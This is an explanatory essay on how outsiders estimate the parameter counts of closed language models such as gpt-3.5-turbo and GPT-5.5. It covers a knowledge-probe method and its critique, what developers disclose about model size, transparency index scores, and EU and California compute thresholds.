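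Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven levels of difficulty using six reference models, most of them larger than the one before. A question belongs to the third level, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. The seventh level contains the questions that none of the six could answer. The curve that converts scores into sizes is a straight line when sizes are plotted on a logarithmic scale.

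The first version of the paper, from April 2026, used 89 open-weight models and estimated that GPT-5.5, then one of OpenAI's newest models, had 9.7 trillion parameters. The number spread on Twitter. Two researchers then reproduced the work from Li's published code and found that the estimate depended heavily on how Li had scored the answers.

Chan and Sturgeon (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, found two main problems, the first in how wrong answers were scored. A correct answer earned a point, a refusal earned nothing and a wrong answer lost a point, so a model that guessed badly could have a negative score on the hard levels. Li reported keeping these negative scores, but the code replaced them with zero.

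This mostly helped small models, which guess a lot. Without the replacement, the average score of models under 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models over 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. Raising the small models' scores makes the line flatter, and on a flatter line a high score corresponds to a much larger model. The size estimates are very sensitive to this kind of choice because the line uses a logarithmic scale. On Li's original line, an extra four or five percentage points doubled the estimated size.

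The second problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. One asked which country Cape Simpson is in and accepted only Greenland, although there are also Cape Simpsons in Alaska and Antarctica. About a quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name that several researchers share.

After correcting both problems, Chan and Sturgeon estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They don't consider this estimate reliable either, and present it to show how much the result depends on the method. Models of known size also gave mixed results. The estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, fell from 3.1 trillion before the corrections to 680 billion after them. But the basic relationship between knowledge and size held in all their tests.

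Li has since revised the paper in response to the two critics, removing 89 questions and no longer deducting points for wrong answers. The revised estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li also reports that deducting a point for each wrong answer gives an estimate of 4.9 trillion if negative scores are set to zero and 1.5 trillion if they aren't. The critics' lower number therefore seems to come mainly from the scoring and not from the bad questions.

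Li argues that a rule without penalties is best because it leaves nothing to adjust. That is reasonable, but the rule counts a refusal to answer as a lack of knowledge. The estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus models fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. Li therefore regards the results for such models as lower limits.

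### What the knowledge test adds for gpt-3.5-turbo

The dispute matters less for gpt-3.5-turbo than for GPT-5.5. Only a couple of the open-weight models used to fit the line are clearly larger than 1 trillion parameters, so the estimate for GPT-5.5 depends on extending the line beyond most of the data. gpt-3.5-turbo scores well within the range of the open models. Li's tables give its score but no size, and readers can compare that score directly with the scores of models of known size, without using the line.

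The table below shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the seven levels and overall. The fourth level includes the founding year of a state park, and the fifth includes the founding year of a small town in Maine.

| Model | Parameters | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 64 | 26 | 7 | 43.5 |
| Mistral Small | 24B | 81 | 50 | 10 | 48.9 |
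| Gemma 3 27B | 27B | 64 | 36 | 15 | 46.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71B | 86 | 72 | 32 | 57.0 |
| Command A | 111B | 93 | 77 | 39 | 61.2 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | not published | 94 | 75 | 48 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671B | 96 | 89 | 64 | 68.8 |

Cohere's Command A is the smallest open-weight model in Li's results with an overall score above 60%. No open-weight model with 35 billion parameters or fewer scores above 55%. If gpt-3.5-turbo had 20 billion parameters, it would contain far more knowledge than any open-weight model of similar size, including those released two or three years later.

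OpenAI might have found a better way to train a small model to recall facts. The open-weight models provide little evidence for this, because newer ones don't recall noticeably more than older ones of the same size. Li compared 100 of them from September 2023 to June 2026 and found a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, too small to distinguish from zero. Chan and Sturgeon had also found no clear gain in the data from the first version. But only two of these models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, came from OpenAI, and a company that chose its training text for factual content might do better.

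The knowledge score and the width are easier to reconcile if gpt-3.5-turbo is a mixture-of-experts model. A standard dense model with 100 billion parameters would need nearly 400 layers to stay within the width that Finlayson and colleagues measured. A mixture-of-experts model could have the same width, a modest number of active parameters and enough total parameters to store the facts. This assumes that Li tested version 0125 or something close to it. Li probably did, but the model is listed only as "gpt-3.5-turbo", so this isn't certain.

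Li's results table also has a column for parameter counts. The entry is blank for gpt-3.5-turbo and for nearly all of OpenAI's other closed models. The exception is GPT-4, which is listed at 1.8 trillion, the rumoured figure, in the same column as sizes that developers have published.

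## What developers disclose about model size, and what secrecy costs

OpenAI gave no size for GPT-3.5 when it launched ChatGPT, and in March 2023 it announced that it was also keeping GPT-4's size secret. It had been more open in 2020, when its paper on GPT-3 listed eight versions of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, with the number of layers and the width of each. Readers could check the parameter counts by putting the layer counts and widths into the standard formula.

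OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) came out two weeks after gpt-3.5-turbo went on sale. It contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size)", and also omits the hardware, training compute and how OpenAI built the training data. OpenAI briefly cites competition and the safety implications of large models as its reasons.

The report contains plenty of other information. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and a chart shows how accurate the prediction was. But the chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1 and shows the other models' compute as fractions of that, so readers can't tell how much OpenAI used. The report also gives GPT-3.5's results on dozens of exams, including a score in the bottom tenth on the American bar exam, but doesn't state the model's size.

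Two months later, Google also withheld the size of PaLM 2, although it had published the size of its predecessor, PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters.

### The arguments over secrecy

OpenAI didn't explain how knowing GPT-4's size would help its competitors, but the reasons are easy to guess. A rival who knows the size can estimate roughly how much memory and computation a given level of quality requires, and therefore what the model costs to run and how much profit its owner makes. The size can also show that a goal is within reach, as members of r/LocalLLaMA concluded from the CodeFusion table.

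Anthropic still uses the competition argument, and for more than model size. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described this as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

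Under this compromise, a few outsiders see the evidence and everyone else has to trust them. OpenAI had proposed something similar in 2023, when it planned to give further technical details to third parties who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against "the scientific value of further transparency".

Safety seems a weaker reason to withhold a parameter count than a training recipe. A detailed recipe could help somebody build a dangerous model, but the figure of 20 billion doesn't explain how to train one. It wouldn't help much with an attack either, since Carlini and colleagues measured the width of gpt-3.5-turbo without knowing its parameter count.

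In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) also doubt that security requires so much secrecy. Eight of the 13 companies they studied disclosed how they protect their models' parameters from theft, which sounds more sensitive than the number of parameters. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

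Model size is a poor guide to ability, as gpt-oss-20b shows, and people also defend secrecy on the grounds that publishing the size would mislead the public. But this is a better argument for publishing the number of active parameters and the amount of training text as well. Readers still cared about the size when it was secret, and they ended up with a number from Forbes.

Wan and colleagues argue that the public needs information about AI companies to hold them to account, limit harm and keep the market competitive. They complain that developers publish long model cards and technical reports that leave out the most basic facts about the model.

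Without knowing ChatGPT's size, Singh and colleagues couldn't say how much larger it was than CodeFusion. Outsiders also can't check a company's claim that it has made its models more efficient if they don't know whether it improved the training, shrank the model or bought faster chips.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities run, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. Each company's score is based on its flagship model. The index has had three editions, the first in October 2023, the same month as the CodeFusion paper.

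| Edition | Companies | Average score | Companies that disclosed model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 2 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | at least 9 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | at least 6 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gave only Meta's Llama 2 and Hugging Face's BLOOMZ the point for disclosing model size. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 did not receive it, nor did the image generator Stable Diffusion 2, although anyone could download that model and count its parameters. No company stated its training compute precisely enough to receive the point for compute, although several gave enough information to estimate it.

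Scores improved in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) partly because the researchers began asking companies to fill in a report, and many added facts they had never published. Six companies gave new information about training compute. The 14 companies received 89% of the available points for "model basics", a group of six questions that includes size. That figure and the changes since 2023 imply that at least nine of them disclosed a size. OpenAI received half the points in this group, the same as in 2023, when it had not disclosed GPT-4's size, architecture or components.

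The average score fell partly because the 2025 edition made several questions stricter. To get the point for a model's basic properties, a company now had to disclose all of them, including the model's size. Six companies did: AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on all four questions about the model itself. Anthropic scored one out of four, for disclosing which other models its model was derived from. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined to in 2025.

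Five of the six companies that disclosed their model's size had an open-weight flagship. Such companies give up little by disclosing it, since anyone can count the parameters of an open-weight model. The sixth, Writer, published the size of a closed model. Mistral switched from an open-weight flagship in 2024 to the closed Mistral Medium 3 in 2025, and its total score fell by 37 points. OpenAI published the size of gpt-oss-20b to the nearest hundred million parameters, along with the number of experts, but gives no size for the closed models it sells.

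Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure is largely a choice, because IBM scored 95 and companies in similar positions scored far less. IBM published the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite model, about $10 million, only $2 million of which was for the final pre-training run. But IBM may risk less by disclosing than OpenAI would, because it sells mainly to other companies, and Wan and colleagues point out that such customers have more reason to ask how a supplier built its model.

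### Guesses in research papers

Researchers began guessing the size of GPT-4 within weeks. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) combined the loss chart from OpenAI's report with an older scaling law and estimated about 17 trillion parameters. But training a model of that size would have taken about 28 trillion tokens, roughly 60 times what had been available for GPT-3, so the paper suggested that GPT-4 was more likely a mixture-of-experts model. Its 17 trillion figure was almost ten times the 1.8 trillion that later became the standard rumour.

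In December 2024, another Microsoft paper, *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024), listed unpublished model sizes. It tested whether language models and doctors could find and correct mistakes in clinical notes. The lead author worked in Microsoft's health AI group, but most of the researchers worked at the University of Washington. The table shows these sizes and how often each model, given instructions but no example, correctly judged whether a note contained a mistake.

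| Model | Parameters listed | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 7B | 52.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 8B | 60.9% |
| o1-mini | about 100B | 69.1% |
| ChatGPT | about 175B | 48.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 175B | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o | about 200B | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | about 300B | 67.5% |
| GPT-4 | about 1.76T | 65.7% |

Only the size of Phi-3, Microsoft's own model, was official. Ben Abacha and colleagues were much more open about this than Singh and colleagues had been. They said they had taken the estimates from public articles, "cannot vouch for their accuracy" and included the numbers only to put the results in context. They listed five web addresses as sources, although one is a shortened link that doesn't show where it leads.

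Despite the disclaimer, the paper's main results table uses the guesses to group models under headings such as "~100-300B" and "~1.7T". Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash is in the 100–300B group, although the paper gives no estimate of its size.

The guesses also affect how readers interpret the results. ChatGPT did slightly worse than a program that reported a mistake in every note, which would have been right 51% of the time. It also scored lower than GPT-4o-mini. If the size estimate for GPT-4o-mini is right, that model is about 22 times smaller than a ChatGPT with 175 billion parameters, but only 2.5 times smaller than one with 20 billion. The smaller gap would make the result much less surprising.

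Two Microsoft papers, 14 months apart, put ChatGPT at 20 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers may have tested different versions, but that probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups took their numbers from the web. Their reliance on web sources is also evidence against the suspected cover-up. If ChatGPT's size had been common knowledge inside Microsoft, Ben Abacha and colleagues would hardly have needed to look for it on technology blogs.

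### Why regulators care

Some laws apply stricter rules to a model if its training took more than a certain number of operations, and this number depends on the model's size. A dense model needs about six operations per parameter for each training token. Two of them, a multiplication and an addition, go into the prediction, and about four more go into working out how the parameter should change. So:

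training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3.15 × 10^23 operations, very close to the figure OpenAI published. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model for such risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

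The two sizes Microsoft's researchers gave for ChatGPT could fall on either side of this line. The table uses 13 trillion training tokens, as in the r/LocalLLaMA scaling-law calculation.

| Assumed size (dense) | Compute with 13T tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20B | 1.6 × 10^24 | 83T |
| 175B | 1.4 × 10^25 | 9.5T |

This is only an illustration, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much text it used, and the Act's rules for such models didn't apply until August 2025. It also assumes a dense model. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula uses the active parameters, so one with 175 billion total parameters and 20 billion active would stay well below the threshold. A regulator who knew only the total would overestimate its training compute almost ninefold.

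### What the law requires

Annex XI of the EU's AI Act requires developers to document a model's architecture and number of parameters, and they must give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Under Annex XII, they must also disclose both facts to companies that build the model into their own products. Developers of open-source models are exempt from both annexes if they publish the parameters and the architecture, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

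Neither annex gives the public a right to see the number, so researchers still have to guess the size of a model even when EU officials can find it out. Developers have to publish a summary of their training data, but Wan and colleagues note that the Act otherwise requires little public transparency. A voluntary code of practice encourages companies to consider publishing more of their documentation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Wan and colleagues think it came too late to affect the 2025 scores.

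California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations. A dense 175B model would need about 95 trillion training tokens to reach it. Before releasing a new model above the threshold, a developer must publish a report that includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but the law doesn't require the number of parameters. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports and doesn't require developers to publish a model's size either.

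### Estimates of training compute

Outsiders also have to guess how much compute companies use, and Anthropic has corrected such guesses at least twice. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a correction from Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI. After Mollick published an article on new models, Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

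The other, much broader correction came on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models had typically been too high. He said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with under 10^26 operations.

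Kaplan's limit applies to most but not all of the models, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had exceeded it. backslashN worried about what Kaplan's statement meant for international agreements on AI, because many proposals rely on monitoring the largest computer clusters. That works less well if a smaller, unmonitored cluster can train a frontier model.

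Outsiders can't infer the models' sizes from the limit. With 10^26 operations, a company could train a model with about 830 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, or one with about 170 billion on 100 trillion. Many of the models used "considerably less" compute, in Anthropic's words, so they could be smaller still.

Kaplan was replying to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published a chart of the company's pretraining loss in November. Pachocki suggested that companies could agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan called the chart a valuable contribution, because "labs rarely share this kind of data", and published Anthropic's own. OpenAI's chart goes back to GPT-3.5, but the scaling law shows that the loss alone isn't enough to tell whether a model has 20 billion parameters or 175 billion.
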